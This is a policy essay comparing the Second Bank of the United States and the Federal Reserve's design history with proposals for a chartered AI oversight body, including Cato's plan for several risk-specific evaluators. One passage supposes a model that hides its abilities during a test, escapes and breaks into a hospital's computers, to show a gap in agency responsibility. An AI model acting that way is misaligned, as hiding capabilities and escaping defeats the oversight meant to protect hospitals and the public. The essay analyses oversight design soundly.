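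Biddle handled Jackson badly. Rumours had spread that branch officers in New Hampshire, Kentucky and Louisiana had used the Bank's money and influence against Jackson's supporters in the 1828 election. When a cabinet member asked Biddle to investigate, he and his board replied that they owed the Treasury "not the slightest responsibility of any description whatsoever" for their officers' politics. The government owned a fifth of the Bank and kept its money there, so the request was reasonable, and Biddle could have granted it without much harm to the Bank. His refusal also suggested that the five public directors gave the public very little say.

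By December 1831 Jackson was signalling that he might accept a reformed Bank. Henry Clay, who was about to run against him for president, and Senator Daniel Webster, who did legal work for the Bank, urged Biddle to apply for renewal at once. They thought Jackson would not dare to veto the renewal just before an election, and that a veto would lose him votes if he did. This was good advice for Clay's campaign, but it tied the Bank's survival to one party's success. Biddle applied in January 1832.

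Biddle had a better reason than his allies did for seeking a new charter before the election. *The Bank War* (Wells 2023) quotes him asking what security he had that Jackson would not veto the bill once the election was over. If Jackson won, his second term would run until March 1837, a year after the charter expired, so any renewal before the deadline would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He would also never have to face the voters again. Biddle could have used the remaining years to negotiate, but he would have had to trust a president who had called his Bank unconstitutional.

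### Loans to congressmen and editors

The Bank was also lending to the people who would decide its future. In 1830 it lent about $192,000 to 52 members of Congress, according to figures a Senate committee published in 1834. In 1832, the year of the renewal bill, it lent about $478,000 to 44 members. The average loan rose from roughly $3,700 to $10,900. The Bank also paid Webster a retainer, and in December 1833, during the fight over the deposits, he wrote to Biddle that it had not been "renewed or refreshed as usual."

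A House inquiry in 1832 found that the Bank had lent nearly $53,000 to the editors of the *New York Courier and Enquirer*, a newspaper that had supported Jackson and then switched from attacking the Bank to defending it. Biddle also used the Bank's money to place favourable articles in the press.

Davies calls some of this bribery. The loans alone do not prove it. The Bank was the country's largest lender, and many congressmen were men of property who borrowed for ordinary reasons and had to repay the money. But the average loan nearly tripled in the year of the vote, which is hard to explain by chance.

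The lending damaged the Bank's defence because opponents could dismiss its supporters as paid. Biddle had a good case about the currency, but he made it through editors and senators who owed the Bank money. A majority of the House committee that investigated the Bank in 1832 recommended delaying the renewal bill to allow further investigation. Congress passed the bill anyway, and Jackson cited the unfinished inquiry in his veto. The loans probably gained the Bank little. It already had majorities in both houses, and it failed to win over the Jackson allies whose votes it needed to override a veto.

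### The veto of July 10, 1832

The Senate passed the renewal 28 to 20 on June 11, and the House passed it 107 to 85 on July 3 (dates from EBSCO's *Jackson Vetoes Rechartering of the Bank of the United States*). The bill would have extended the charter by fifteen years in exchange for $200,000 a year. It also limited the Bank's branches and landholdings and let Congress ban its small notes. By Wells's count, the bill included seven of the ten reforms Jackson had asked for.

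Jackson returned the bill to the Senate a week later with a long message, *Bank Veto* (1832). According to the National Archives' *Bank Bill*, earlier presidents had vetoed only ten bills, always on constitutional grounds. Jackson gave constitutional reasons too, but he also wrote about money, foreigners and class, in language his supporters could print and read aloud.

Jackson first objected that Congress was selling the charter for too little. Investors owned $28 million of stock, and he estimated that renewal would make it worth $42 million even after the Bank had paid its annual fee. He added the $3 million in fees to that $14 million gain and valued the monopoly at $17 million, so by his estimate Congress was selling it for less than a fifth of its worth. He asked why the government did not auction the stock and keep the difference, and he pointed out that other rich investors had offered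 better terms. His estimate of the share price was a guess, but his complaint was fair, because if the charter was valuable, Congress had no good reason to give most of that value to the existing stockholders.

Jackson next charged that the Bank drained money from the West. Investors in nine western and southwestern states held only $140,200 of its stock, about half of one per cent, yet those states produced $1.64 million of its $3.46 million profit in 1831, nearly half. They produced so much partly because the Bank had lent so much there, and the figures don't show how borrowers benefited. Campbell describes the Bank's western and southern lending as cheap credit that let planters and merchants sell crops without waiting months for payment.

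Foreigners held $8.4 million of the stock, and Jackson warned that a bank in their hands would help the enemy in a war. He acknowledged that they could not vote for directors, but argued that this was dangerous too. The more shares foreigners bought, the fewer citizens were left to choose the board, until a small group might re-elect itself every year. Jackson feared that power would end up with "a few men irresponsible to the people." Biddle's hold over the stockholders' votes made this more plausible than it sounds.

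Jackson devoted much of his veto message to the Constitution. The Supreme Court had upheld the Bank, but he answered that Congress, president and Court "must each for itself be guided by its own opinion of the Constitution." He argued that precedent did not settle the question, because Congress had decided for a national bank in 1791 and 1816 and against one in 1811 and 1815. He also denied that one Congress could bind later ones not to charter a competitor. If he was right, a legislature cannot commit its successors to leave a public-private body alone, and a charter protects such a body only as long as politicians choose to honour it.

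In a passage near the end of his veto message that people still quote, Jackson accepted that talent and work would always make some people richer than others, but he objected to laws that added artificial advantages "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful." He said that farmers, mechanics and labourers, who had no time or means to obtain such favours, had a right to complain. As in 1811, a good record did not answer the objection, because the better the Bank did, the more its privileges were worth.

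Jackson wrote that a national bank could be designed within the Constitution and that he would have cheerfully supplied a plan if asked. He may have been sincere, but in three years as president he had not sent Congress a detailed plan.

On July 13 the Senate voted 22 to 19 to override Jackson's veto, according to Voteview's *22nd Congress > Senate > Vote 277*, but with 41 senators voting, an override needed 28 votes. Biddle dismissed the veto message as "a manifesto of anarchy" and openly backed Clay, using the Bank's money to distribute his speeches. In November Jackson won more than four times as many electoral votes as Clay. He took this as a mandate to end the Bank, but voters had other reasons to choose a popular general, and his share of the popular vote was slightly lower than in 1828.

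### How Jackson removed the deposits

The veto meant the Bank would close in 1836. Jackson did not want to wait, partly because he thought Biddle would use the government's money to fight for a new charter. Under section 16 of the charter, the government had to deposit its money in the Bank "unless the Secretary of the Treasury shall at any time otherwise order and direct." A secretary who gave such an order had to tell Congress his reasons, but he did not need its permission.

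Treasury Secretary Louis McLane and most of the cabinet opposed moving the government's deposits out of the Bank. In March 1833 the House voted overwhelmingly that the deposits were safe where they were. Jackson moved McLane to the State Department and replaced him with William Duane, an opponent of the Bank, according to the encyclopedia article *Removal of Deposits*. On September 18 Jackson read the cabinet a paper setting October 1 as the date for the removal. To his surprise, Duane refused to give the order. The charter gave the decision to the Treasury secretary, but the president could dismiss the secretary, so Jackson replaced Duane with his attorney general, Roger Taney, who signed the order.

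Jackson got some help from the Bank's five public directors. Congress had given the public too few seats on the board for them to stop Biddle's spending on printing, but they could report it to the president. In October, the Newbern Sentinel, a North Carolina newspaper, published their report alongside Jackson's cabinet paper.

Senator Thomas Hart Benton, one of Jackson's closest allies, writes in his memoir *Thirty Years' View* that Taney only told revenue collectors to stop depositing money in the Bank. The Treasury left the existing balance there and paid its ordinary bills from it until little remained. Wells puts the government's deposits at $7.5 million in November 1833 and around $2 million the following March. Without new revenue, the Bank also stopped receiving large quantities of state banks' notes, so it lost its means of restraining their lending. It still had its charter, branches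 and private customers, but it could no longer act as a central bank.

The Treasury first deposited new revenue in seven large state banks in eastern cities, including the Union Bank of Baltimore, in which Taney owned stock. Amos Kendall, a Treasury official and adviser to Jackson, wanted banks "in hands politically friendly." Jackson's administration was thus favouring its political friends, as he had accused the Bank of doing.

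### Biddle's contraction and the Senate's censure

Biddle answered by cutting credit. The Bank had to lend less anyway, because it was losing a large depositor and its charter would expire in little more than two years. But its loans fell by $18 million within a few months, according to American Heritage, more than three times the fall in the government's balance. Biddle also made state banks pay their debts to him at once in coin, which forced them to cut their own lending. He hoped the distress would make Congress restore the deposits and perhaps renew the charter. In February 1834 he wrote that "all the other Banks and all the merchants may break," but that his Bank would not.

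Businesses failed, wages fell and workers lost their jobs. At first this seemed to help Biddle. Between December 1833 and June 1834 Congress received more than 700 petitions about the deposits, and Wells, citing work by the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Benjamin Schneer, reports that 70 per cent favoured returning them to the Bank. Jackson sent delegations of businessmen away. As the distress continued, many of the businessmen began to blame Biddle, who gave in and eased credit again. He had shown that one unelected banker could cause a recession to get his way, as Jackson had been warning for years.

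The Bank's supporters controlled the Senate and tried to hold Jackson to account there. In December 1833 they asked for his cabinet paper, which newspapers had already printed, and he refused in a *Special Message*. In his first draft of a censure resolution, Clay condemned Jackson for dismissing Duane and appointing a successor to move the money. On March 28, 1834, the Senate voted 26 to 20 for a vaguer version, which said Jackson had taken powers over the public revenue that neither the Constitution nor the law gave him. Impeachment would have had to start in the House, where Jackson's party had a majority. According to Oxford University Press' *Note on the Censure of President Andrew Jackson*, Clay admitted that no senator believed the House would ever impeach him.

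The censure changed nothing for the Bank. Jackson protested against it in April, and Benton campaigned for nearly three years to remove it from the record. On January 16, 1837, after the Democrats had regained the Senate, senators voted to expunge it by a margin of five votes, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Reverses a Presidential Censure*. The Senate's secretary drew black lines around the censure in the official journal that day and marked it as expunged.

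The Bank's federal charter expired in March 1836. Biddle had already obtained a new charter from Pennsylvania, and he kept the head office open as an ordinary state bank. It speculated badly, he resigned in 1839, and it collapsed in 1841. Defenders of the old Bank could fairly say that the state bank was a different institution, without the government's business, but Biddle had run both.

### Three explanations of the Bank War

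Jackson described the conflict as one between the people and a privileged few, and many historians have broadly agreed. Arthur Schlesinger Jr., in *The Age of Jackson* (1945), saw Jackson's movement as an effort by working people and their allies to restrain business. Resentment of the Bank lingered from 1819, especially in the West, and Davies finds that farmers, labourers and artisans responded to the attacks on it. But public opinion was divided. Many of Jackson's supporters in eastern and midwestern states favoured the Bank, according to the Miller Center's *Jackson opposes Second Bank of the United States*, and most of the 1834 petitions about the deposits supported the Bank.

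Bray Hammond, a former Federal Reserve official, took a more cynical view in *Banks and Politics in America* (1957). He argued that the Bank's most effective enemies were other businessmen, above all in New York, who wanted easier credit and a share of the federal deposits. They used the language of democracy to get them. Wall Street bankers did want the deposits, and in October 1833 The Spectator, a London weekly, attributed Jackson's re-election very largely to people who expected to gain when he moved the money to state banks. Taney's stake in the Baltimore bank also fits Hammond's argument, as does the easy credit that followed. The state banks lent so freely that the money supply grew by about 30 per cent a year from 1834 to 1836.

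The people who gained from the Bank's fall did not necessarily cause it. Jackson distrusted all banks and all paper money. In July 1836 he ordered federal officials to accept only coin for public land, which did not help the banks that Hammond had in mind. In his veto message, he had also criticized the renewal bill for giving state banks a privilege that private citizens lacked. Jean Wilburn found in *Biddle's Bank* (1967) that many state banks had supported renewal. Hammond's account explains the behaviour of some New Yorkers and men like Taney better than it explains Jackson's.

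James Morrison's article *This Means (Bank) War!* (2015) attributes the collapse to corruption and a failure of credible commitments. A commitment is credible if the other side has reason to think its maker will keep it even when doing so is against the maker's interests. Both sides could have gained from a deal in which Jackson accepted a reformed Bank and Biddle stayed out of politics. But Biddle could not rely on Jackson's goodwill after the election. Jackson could not rely on a bank that lent to congressmen and editors to stay neutral once its charter was extended by fifteen years, so each man protected himself in a way that confirmed the other's fears.

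This explanation fits the negotiations of 1831 and 1832 best, and Biddle came close to stating it when he asked what "security" he had. It explains the veto less well. Congress had offered Jackson most of the reforms he had asked for and could have written them into law, but he turned them down against the advice of most of his cabinet. He may not have wanted a deal, at least by that summer. The popular explanation helps here, because resentment of the Bank meant he could refuse without losing the election.

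### The charter, Biddle and Jackson

The charter had two weaknesses. Because it had an expiry date, Jackson could end the Bank by vetoing its renewal, which required the support of little more than a third of one chamber, at a time when neither house would have passed a repeal. The deposits clause also let a single official, whom the president could dismiss, withhold the government's deposits from the Bank without asking Congress.

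To keep restraining state banks, the Bank needed both a permanent charter and protected federal deposits. A permanent charter with the same deposits clause would have left the Bank open but without the government's revenue. If Congress had protected the deposits but kept the expiry date, the Bank would have continued restraining state banks until it closed in March 1836. Anyone proposing a permanent AI oversight body should therefore also ask which of its powers depend on a single official's continued cooperation.

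The charter also let the Bank, a private lender with public duties, do business with politicians. But Biddle chose to lend to them in the middle of a renewal fight, just as he chose how to reply to the Treasury and whether to support Clay. An AI testing body would not make loans, but it could hire former congressmen as consultants or pay for favorable research, and the companies funding it could donate to campaigns. A charter could forbid the body to hire those consultants or fund that research. The companies' donations would be harder to stop, and voters might not distinguish between the companies and the body they fund.

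Biddle's credit contraction helps to explain why Congress did not save the Bank in 1834, when thousands of people were petitioning for a rescue. Some accounts make the contraction the main cause of the Bank's fall, but it came after the veto, the election and the removal of the deposits, so it cannot explain any of them.

The Bank's end depended more on Jackson than on anyone else. Another president from his party might well have signed the recharter bill, as most of his cabinet wished, and few would have replaced two Treasury secretaries to move the deposits. But the Bank's opponents did not need him for long. Clay's party won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1840, and in 1841 it passed two bills for a new national bank. President John Tyler, who had succeeded William Henry Harrison when Harrison died after a month in office, vetoed both.

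## How the Federal Reserve Act gave many groups a stake

The United States went 77 years without a central bank after the Second Bank's federal charter expired in 1836. Humpage (2023) writes in *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure* that politicians avoided the term "central bank" because the two Banks had made it suggest monopoly and special privilege. Even Nelson Aldrich, the Rhode Island Republican behind the first serious plan for a new central bank, used a different name for his.

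When the panic of 1907 began, banks outside the big cities were keeping much of their legal reserve on deposit in New York, where the large banks lent it to stockbrokers. Frightened depositors wanted cash that October, so the New York banks restricted withdrawals, and banks elsewhere feared for their own reserves. The financier J. P. Morgan contained the crisis by raising about $100 million, mostly from other bankers. The panic made the problem hard to ignore. Reformers largely agreed that the country's bank reserves should be pooled in an institution that could lend them out in an emergency, but they disagreed about who should run it.

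### A bankers' plan and a compromise

Aldrich worked out his plan at a secret meeting with New York bankers on Jekyll Island, Georgia. It called for a National Reserve Association with fifteen bank-owned branches that would all charge the same interest rate. Bankers would hold 39 of the 45 seats on its board, according to *Theodore Roosevelt, the Election of 1912, and the Founding of the Federal Reserve* (Jaremski and Wheelock, 2024). The president would pick its governor from a list the bankers supplied. Like Hamilton, Aldrich wanted to keep politicians out, and his plan also left a newly elected party almost no seats to fill.

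The Democrats won the House in 1910 and never took up Aldrich's bill. Their 1912 platform, largely drafted by the populist William Jennings Bryan, opposed both the bill and any central bank. Carter Glass, the Virginia congressman who wrote the Democratic alternative, distrusted Wall Street and Washington about equally. He proposed fifteen to twenty regional banks that local banks would own and run, with almost no central authority over them. Woodrow Wilson, the new president, asked for a "capstone", a public board in Washington. Bryan, by then secretary of state, and Senator Robert Owen of Oklahoma also wanted the government to back the new paper money. The Glass-Owen bill combined these demands, and Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act on December 23, 1913.

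| Group | What it feared | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Bryan and the agrarian Democrats | Wall Street control of money | A board of public officials, government-backed notes, and central bank credit against farm loans |
| Country banks | Dependence on New York | A regional bank to hold their reserves, with its own interest rate and directors they helped elect |
| New York and other big-city banks | A system run by politicians | Lower reserve requirements, new rights to finance foreign trade, and an advisory council |
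| Glass and southern conservatives | Central control by anyone | Eight to twelve separate regional banks |
| Wilson | Rule by bankers | A board whose members he would appoint |

No group got everything it wanted. Benjamin Strong, who later ran the New York regional bank, complained beforehand that regional rivalry would tear the system apart. But only two Democrats in Congress voted against the final bill, and 41 House Republicans and three Republican senators voted for it. Democratic votes alone could have passed the bill, so the concessions mattered mainly because they held together a party that included both Glass and Bryan.

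*Political Compromise and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jeong, Miller and Sobel, 2009) analyses senators' votes on the bill and concludes that the Federal Reserve's independence came out of bargaining among groups, without anyone designing it. The founders did not set out to build a coalition that would protect the system for a century. Luck also helped, because Theodore Roosevelt's third-party campaign had split the Republican vote in 1912. Jaremski and Wheelock calculate that if every Progressive vote had gone to a Republican, Republicans would have won the House 224 to 211, along with the Senate and the presidency. They might then have passed something like Aldrich's plan, or nothing. That assumption is generous, though, and under stricter ones the House could have gone either way.

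### Nine directors and a reason to keep them

Each regional Federal Reserve Bank has nine directors. The member banks in its district elect three Class A directors to represent themselves and three Class B directors, who may not be bankers, to represent the district's farmers, merchants and manufacturers. The Board in Washington appoints the three Class C directors, including the chairman. The 1913 Act sorted each district's member banks into three groups by size, and each group elected one Class A and one Class B director, so the largest banks could not fill every elected seat. The twelve districts had 108 directors in total, 72 of them locally elected.

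Every national (federally chartered) bank had to join and buy stock in its Reserve Bank, while state-chartered banks could choose whether to join. VoxEU's *The enduring structure of the Federal Reserve System* lists the benefits of membership as access to loans and other services, a dividend and a vote for directors. The dividend was only 6 per cent. Bryan and Champ note that the rest of the profit goes to the Treasury, which greatly weakens Jackson's complaint that Congress was selling a privilege too cheaply. The services were probably worth more to a small bank than the dividend. It could turn its customers' loans into cash when depositors wanted their money, and settle payments with banks in distant cities.

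The Second Bank also had local staff, in 25 branches, so local presence alone doesn't explain the difference. Those branches competed with local banks for customers and answered to Biddle in Philadelphia, whereas a Reserve Bank lent to local banks and had their neighbours on its board. A state bank in Ohio would lose a rival, and perhaps an occasional lender, if Congress closed the Second Bank, but a member bank there would lose its emergency lender, its dividend and its vote if Congress closed the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. The member bank could also explain this to its senator, who would otherwise have little reason to care about monetary institutions.

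### Picking the twelve cities

The Act let a committee of three Wilson officials choose eight to twelve cities for the Reserve Banks. They travelled 10,000 miles in six weeks and held hearings in eighteen cities, according to Ghizoni's *Reserve Bank Organization Committee*. Thirty-seven cities applied, many of them expecting a Reserve Bank to bring growth. The committee also asked every national bank to name its first, second and third choice of city.

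That poll is the best evidence on how the committee decided. In *Banker Preferences, Interbank Connections, and the Enduring Structure of the Federal Reserve System* (2015), Jaremski and Wheelock compared the applicant cities, counting close neighbours such as Minneapolis and St. Paul as one. After controlling for population, growth, bank capital and political connections, they found that doubling a city's first-choice votes raised its chance of winning a Reserve Bank by about 17 percentage points. All twelve winners were among the top eighteen in the poll. Only Cleveland trailed rivals in its own district, with fewer votes than Pittsburgh or Cincinnati.

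Cities that failed to win a Reserve Bank could still get a branch. By 1920 the system had opened branches in 15 of the 20 most popular of these cities, including New Orleans and Baltimore, where crowds had protested against the committee's decision. Using county maps drawn up by the committee's staff, Jaremski and Wheelock found that 84 per cent of counties with recorded votes ended up in a district with a Reserve Bank or branch in the city their banks preferred. Many state banks joined the system only after a branch opened nearby.

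Newspapers and politicians suspected favouritism. Missouri got two Reserve Banks, and Richmond was in Glass's home state. Binder and Spindel (2013), in *Monetary Politics*, argue that political interests shaped the Democrats' choices. But McAvoy (2006), in *How were the Federal Reserve Bank locations selected?*, found that economic traits and bankers' preferences predicted the winners better than party politics did. Jaremski and Wheelock detected a small advantage for states with members on the congressional banking committees, but for Reserve Banks that advantage disappeared when they excluded New York. The economic explanation looks stronger, although the two are hard to separate because giving future stockholders what they had asked for was also good politics, even if no senator lobbied the committee.

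The choice of cities was also conservative. Bankers mostly voted for cities where they already kept deposits with larger banks, so the committee built the new system on the network that reformers had wanted to replace. The map has hardly changed since. Some members of the new Board soon tried to merge the twelve districts into nine, as the big eastern banks wanted, but the attorney general ruled that they had no power to abolish a district. All twelve Reserve Banks are still in their original cities, including four in the northeast and Ohio, an arrangement few people would choose today. A structure with this many local beneficiaries is hard to abolish, and its flaws are hard to correct.

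### Twelve banks in a depression

The compromise left unclear who was in charge. Each Reserve Bank could "establish" the interest rate at which it lent to members, subject to "review and determination" by the Board. As Humpage points out, "establish" and "determination" mean much the same thing. The Reserve Banks treated the Board's review as a formality, while the Board believed it could set the rate itself.

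Buying government securities, which puts money into the banking system, was harder still to coordinate because each Reserve Bank decided for itself whether to buy. Several began planning their purchases together in 1922, and by 1930 all twelve belonged to a joint conference, but any of them could stay out. In the spring of 1932, deep in the Depression, they bought on an unprecedented scale, and the economy seemed ready to recover. That summer the Reserve Banks disagreed and the buying stopped. *Banking Act of 1935*, by Richardson, Komai and Gou, describes how several Reserve Banks refused to join in purchases or lend to other Reserve Banks during the banking crisis of February and March 1933. The Federal Reserve Act allowed the Board to order such loans, a power Wilson, Glass and Owen had included to make the regions cooperate, but it evidently wasn't enough.

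Binder and Spindel call the Reserve Banks' failure to coordinate a key contributor to the onset of the Depression. That seems too strong, because according to Richardson and his colleagues the voluntary arrangement worked tolerably until mid-1932. The claim fits the later collapse much better. Even then, the Reserve Banks' leaders disagreed about what to do, and a single central authority might have chosen the wrong policy for the whole country.

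Mississippi shows how much a district's policy could matter. The Atlanta Reserve Bank served one part of the state and lent freely to banks in trouble, while the St. Louis Reserve Bank served the other and was stricter. The economy did better on Atlanta's side, according to research that Jaremski and Wheelock cite. Decentralization let Atlanta adopt a better policy, but it also meant nobody made St. Louis copy it while the banks there were failing.

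### The bargain of 1935

Congress responded in 1933 by creating the Federal Open Market Committee, made up of the heads of the twelve Reserve Banks, to decide on securities purchases for the whole system. Richardson, Komai and Gou describe its decisions as binding. But Richardson and Wilcox (2024), in *Federal Reserve Independence and Congressional Intent*, say that a Reserve Bank could decline to take part but not act against the common policy. If so, the 1933 reform left much of the problem unsolved.

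Marriner Eccles, the Utah banker President Franklin Roosevelt had put in charge of the Board, wanted to go much further. His amended plan of 1935 gave the Board control of monetary policy, let the president dismiss its members at will, and limited the Reserve Banks to giving advice. Eccles made the respectable democratic argument that voters hold an administration responsible for the economy, so it needs influence over monetary policy. The House passed his plan mostly intact.

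The Senate did not. Glass chaired the subcommittee that held the hearings, and he announced that letters of protest from businesses would fill a dozen issues of the Congressional Record. The critics who testified included directors of many Reserve Banks and members of the bankers' advisory council. The 1913 Act had created those positions, and 22 years later the people who held them were defending the system. In *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, Judge (2026) sees the Reserve Banks' autonomy as the main issue and says Glass used the hearings to present the Banks as a check on the president.

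Local defenders were only partly responsible for the result. They failed in the House, and in the Senate they had the original Act's sponsor in the chair. Many witnesses also supported centralization and objected only to presidential control. Even Roosevelt's Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, told the senators that he wanted the Board independent of the president, though he would have nationalized the Reserve Banks.

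The final law moved power to Washington but kept the regional Reserve Banks open. The Board's seven members received seven of the twelve votes on the Open Market Committee, and Reserve Bank presidents shared the other five. The Board also gained more control over interest rates and over who could run a Reserve Bank. To limit White House influence, Congress removed the Treasury secretary from the Board and gave its members fourteen-year terms. The Reserve Banks kept their stockholders, directors, branches and services. They could no longer block a national policy, but they still had much to lose if the system was abolished. The American Bankers Association endorsed the law.

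Humpage, who spent his career at the Cleveland Reserve Bank and may be biased, argues that politicians find it harder to pressure twelve officials spread across the country than a few in the capital. The arrangement also helped the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), where the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned the regional banks' role in setting policy as one reason to see the institution as separate from ordinary politics.

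### Several AI evaluators instead of one

In 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed dividing up AI oversight too. Congress would charter several private evaluation bodies, each specializing in one kind of risk and each under a different federal agency. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would link them by tracking technical progress, deciding which models count as frontier and setting a minimum standard for tests. A federal agency would either make any decision to block a model or punish a company, or promptly review it before it took effect.

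Cato mainly worries that a single powerful private regulator would gradually become a government one. It cites securities regulation, where the SEC began in the 1930s as a distant backstop to the industry's own regulators and gained far more control over them in 1975. Separate bodies would each hold less power and might attract less federal control. They could also build deeper expertise and expose lax bodies by auditing one another. Cato acknowledges that companies might choose the most lenient evaluator, so it wants a common minimum standard.

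The plan would win fewer defenders than it appears to. The Federal Reserve's districts divided the country, so each Reserve Bank had its own member banks and senators. Cato would divide the risks among several bodies, and the same few companies would deal with all of them. The sponsoring agencies would gain work and the evaluators would gain income, but hardly anyone else would benefit. A hostile president would not have to win over twelve regions, because the supervising agencies all sit inside departments he controls. An opponent in Congress, however, would have to abolish several bodies instead of one.

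The plan could also reproduce the confusion of 1932. Suppose a model hides its abilities during a test, escapes and breaks into a hospital's computers. The cyber evaluator would have a claim to the case, and the health department might too, but neither would be responsible for deception or escape. Cato lists loss of control among the risks of frontier AI but names no agency to handle it. CAISI could set a minimum test for it, but somebody would still have to combine the findings and decide quickly. The settlement of 1935 suggests a better division, in which specialists do the testing and one public authority makes the final decision and can order them to cooperate.

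### Who would miss an AI oversight body?

Most people would never deal with a body that tests frontier models. If it closed, a bank in Kansas wouldn't notice unless a dangerous model caused trouble, and nobody can point to the disasters that testing prevented. The body's designers would therefore have to give people outside the AI companies something they use.

Businesses that depend on AI are the most promising group of supporters. A hospital can't test a frontier model for dangerous flaws, and its supplier may replace the model every few months. The body could send the hospital test results before each update, warn it when evaluators find a weakness and help when something goes wrong. A hospital that relied on those warnings would have a reason to ask its senator to defend the body. It would also want new models quickly, so its support might fade if testing caused long delays.

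Insurers could gain nearly as much. To price a policy against AI failures, they need to know how often systems fail and what the failures cost, but each insurer sees only its own claims. A body that collected incident reports could pool the figures and share them without company names. This would work less well for the most serious risks, because some findings would be secret. Insurers could also easily avoid the problem by no longer covering AI losses.

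A seat on the board would not compensate the states if the same law took away their power to regulate, as OpenAI's blueprint and the draft Great American AI Act would. They would gain more from test results they could use when buying software, or from a team that helped their water utilities after an attack. Copying the Federal Reserve's system of twelve regional banks would be a mistake. The Reserve Bank in Kansas City served local banks every day, but a model-testing laboratory there would mostly do work that could be done anywhere. A senator might defend the laboratory because it created jobs, but that support would not justify spreading scarce engineers across twelve cities.

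Workers would probably get only a voice, even with a union seat on the board, because testing AI models for hacking or bioweapons skills doesn't protect anybody's wages. The body could also oversee workplace AI, but that would give it a second, far more contested job. A board seat would give safety staff inside AI companies a voice too, but they could also use a confidential way to report hidden test results, with legal protection against dismissal. They would lose both if the body closed. They are too few to sway an election, but they would make good witnesses at a hearing, much as the Reserve Banks' directors did in 1935.

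The AI companies would have the most to gain, including faster approval, a single set of rules and access to the government's knowledge of threats. But the body would need other supporters too, and on this point the 1913 Act is a poor model, because it let bankers elect the Class B directors, who were supposed to represent the bankers' customers. An AI charter should let hospitals, insurers and other users choose their own directors, since directors who owed their seats to OpenAI or Google would be unconvincing defenders against populist attacks.

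## The Federal Reserve's fights over audits, secrecy and interest rates

The reforms of 1935 strengthened the Federal Reserve's board in Washington but barely required it to explain its actions. For decades the Federal Reserve did not announce its interest-rate decisions, and investors had to work them out from movements in the money market. Most attacks on it since then have been about the level of interest rates or the secrecy in which officials set them. Congress has never come close to closing it, but after several of these fights the Federal Reserve had to publish another report or attend another hearing.

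### The accord of 1951

During the Second World War, the Federal Reserve agreed to keep the Treasury's borrowing cheap by holding the interest rate on long-term government bonds at about 2.5 per cent. To do this, it created money to buy any bonds that other investors would not buy at that rate, so it had little control over how much money it created. When the Korean War pushed up prices in 1950, Federal Reserve officials wanted to end the arrangement, but President Harry Truman wanted to keep it.

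Truman called the Open Market Committee to the White House on January 31, 1951. His administration then announced that the committee had promised to keep supporting the bonds. Marriner Eccles, who had lost the chairmanship but still sat on the Board, gave reporters the committee's record of the meeting, which contained no such promise. On March 4 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve announced an accord that freed the Federal Reserve from holding down the rate.

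Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois had argued the Federal Reserve's case, but Congress passed no law. The independence the Federal Reserve has defended ever since came from an agreement between officials, reached partly because one of them released a document.

### Wright Patman and the laws of the 1970s

Wright Patman, a populist Democrat from Texas, wanted to undo that independence. According to *Independence and accountability* (Binder and Spindel, 2016), he sought to put the Federal Reserve back under the Treasury and the White House and make it ask Congress for money every year. When that failed, he asked for audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had been shut out of most of the Federal Reserve's work since 1933. He introduced sixteen audit proposals, eight of them in 1975, when unemployment reached 9 per cent.

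Patman was right that the public could not see how officials made their decisions, but his remedy would have made the problem worse. President Richard Nixon privately pressed Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve's chairman, to keep the economy strong for the 1972 election. According to Law & Liberty, Nixon told Burns when appointing him, "I know there's the myth of the autonomous Fed." Under Patman's plan, Nixon could have given Burns an order. A published record of their conversations would have been more useful.

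Patman died in 1976. In 1977 Congress gave the Federal Reserve explicit goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. In 1978 the Humphrey-Hawkins Act required it to report and testify to Congress twice a year. Lawmakers could now ask a chairman why he had missed a goal instead of arguing with him about what the goal was. The *Federal Banking Agency Audit Act* (1978) let GAO audit the Federal Reserve again, under conditions that still apply.

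### What government auditors may examine

An outside accounting firm audits the Federal Reserve's accounts every year, and GAO completed twelve audits of its other activities in 2015, though "Audit the Fed" campaigners often imply that nobody checks it. A law, or a request from a committee or member of Congress, can start a GAO audit. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2017) describes what GAO may examine, within limits set by the 1978 law and later additions to it.

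| Subject | May GAO examine it? |
|---|---|
| Bank supervision, payment services, waste and fraud | Yes, since 1978 |
| Emergency help for a single company | Yes, since 2009 |
| Emergency lending programmes, routine loans to banks, and securities purchases | Since 2010, but only the controls and accounts, the collateral, any favouritism towards particular borrowers, and the use of contractors |
| Decisions on interest rates and other monetary policy | No |
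| Dealings with foreign central banks and governments | No |
| Officials' discussions of the matters closed to GAO | No |

GAO may therefore review whether the Federal Reserve took good enough collateral for a loan, but not whether making the loan was wise. The 1978 law forbids GAO from publishing the names of banks or their customers, and the 2010 additions stop it from releasing confidential details of a loan before the Federal Reserve does.

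The case for exempting monetary policy from audits depends on timing. A rise in interest rates eliminates jobs within months, while the lower inflation it brings may take a year or two to appear. If a senator requested an audit six months after a rise, GAO would find laid-off builders and no visible benefit, and it might report just before an election. Officials who expected such reports might put off raising rates. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2014 to 2018, warned of "real-time second guessing of policy decisions." Investors who expected officials to give in would also expect more inflation, which would make inflation harder to control.

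Supporters of a full audit reply that GAO can only write reports, and that Congress has no expert body of its own to judge monetary policy. The second point is a good one, but it is a much stronger argument for reviewing decisions several years later, when their results are known, than for an audit that any unhappy member could request immediately.

### From Volcker's interest rates to Gonzalez's transcripts

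Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979 and set out to end the inflation of the 1970s. Short-term interest rates rose to nearly 20 per cent, and by late 1982 more than a tenth of the workforce was unemployed. Farmers drove tractors to the Federal Reserve's headquarters, and builders mailed it pieces of timber because so few people were buying houses. This was probably the broadest popular protest the institution has faced.

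Congress threatened to legislate but did not take away the Federal Reserve's control of interest rates. Binder and Spindel's *The Myth of Independence* quotes at length from the rate-setting committee's transcripts, which show how closely members watched for political support. In 1980 Volcker told them they had "political support and understanding", and in 1981 another member said they had the new Reagan administration behind them. By 1982 Volcker was warning that a mistake would bring legislation the next year "without a doubt." The Federal Reserve eased policy that year, but inflation had already fallen a long way, so fear of Congress can't be the whole explanation.

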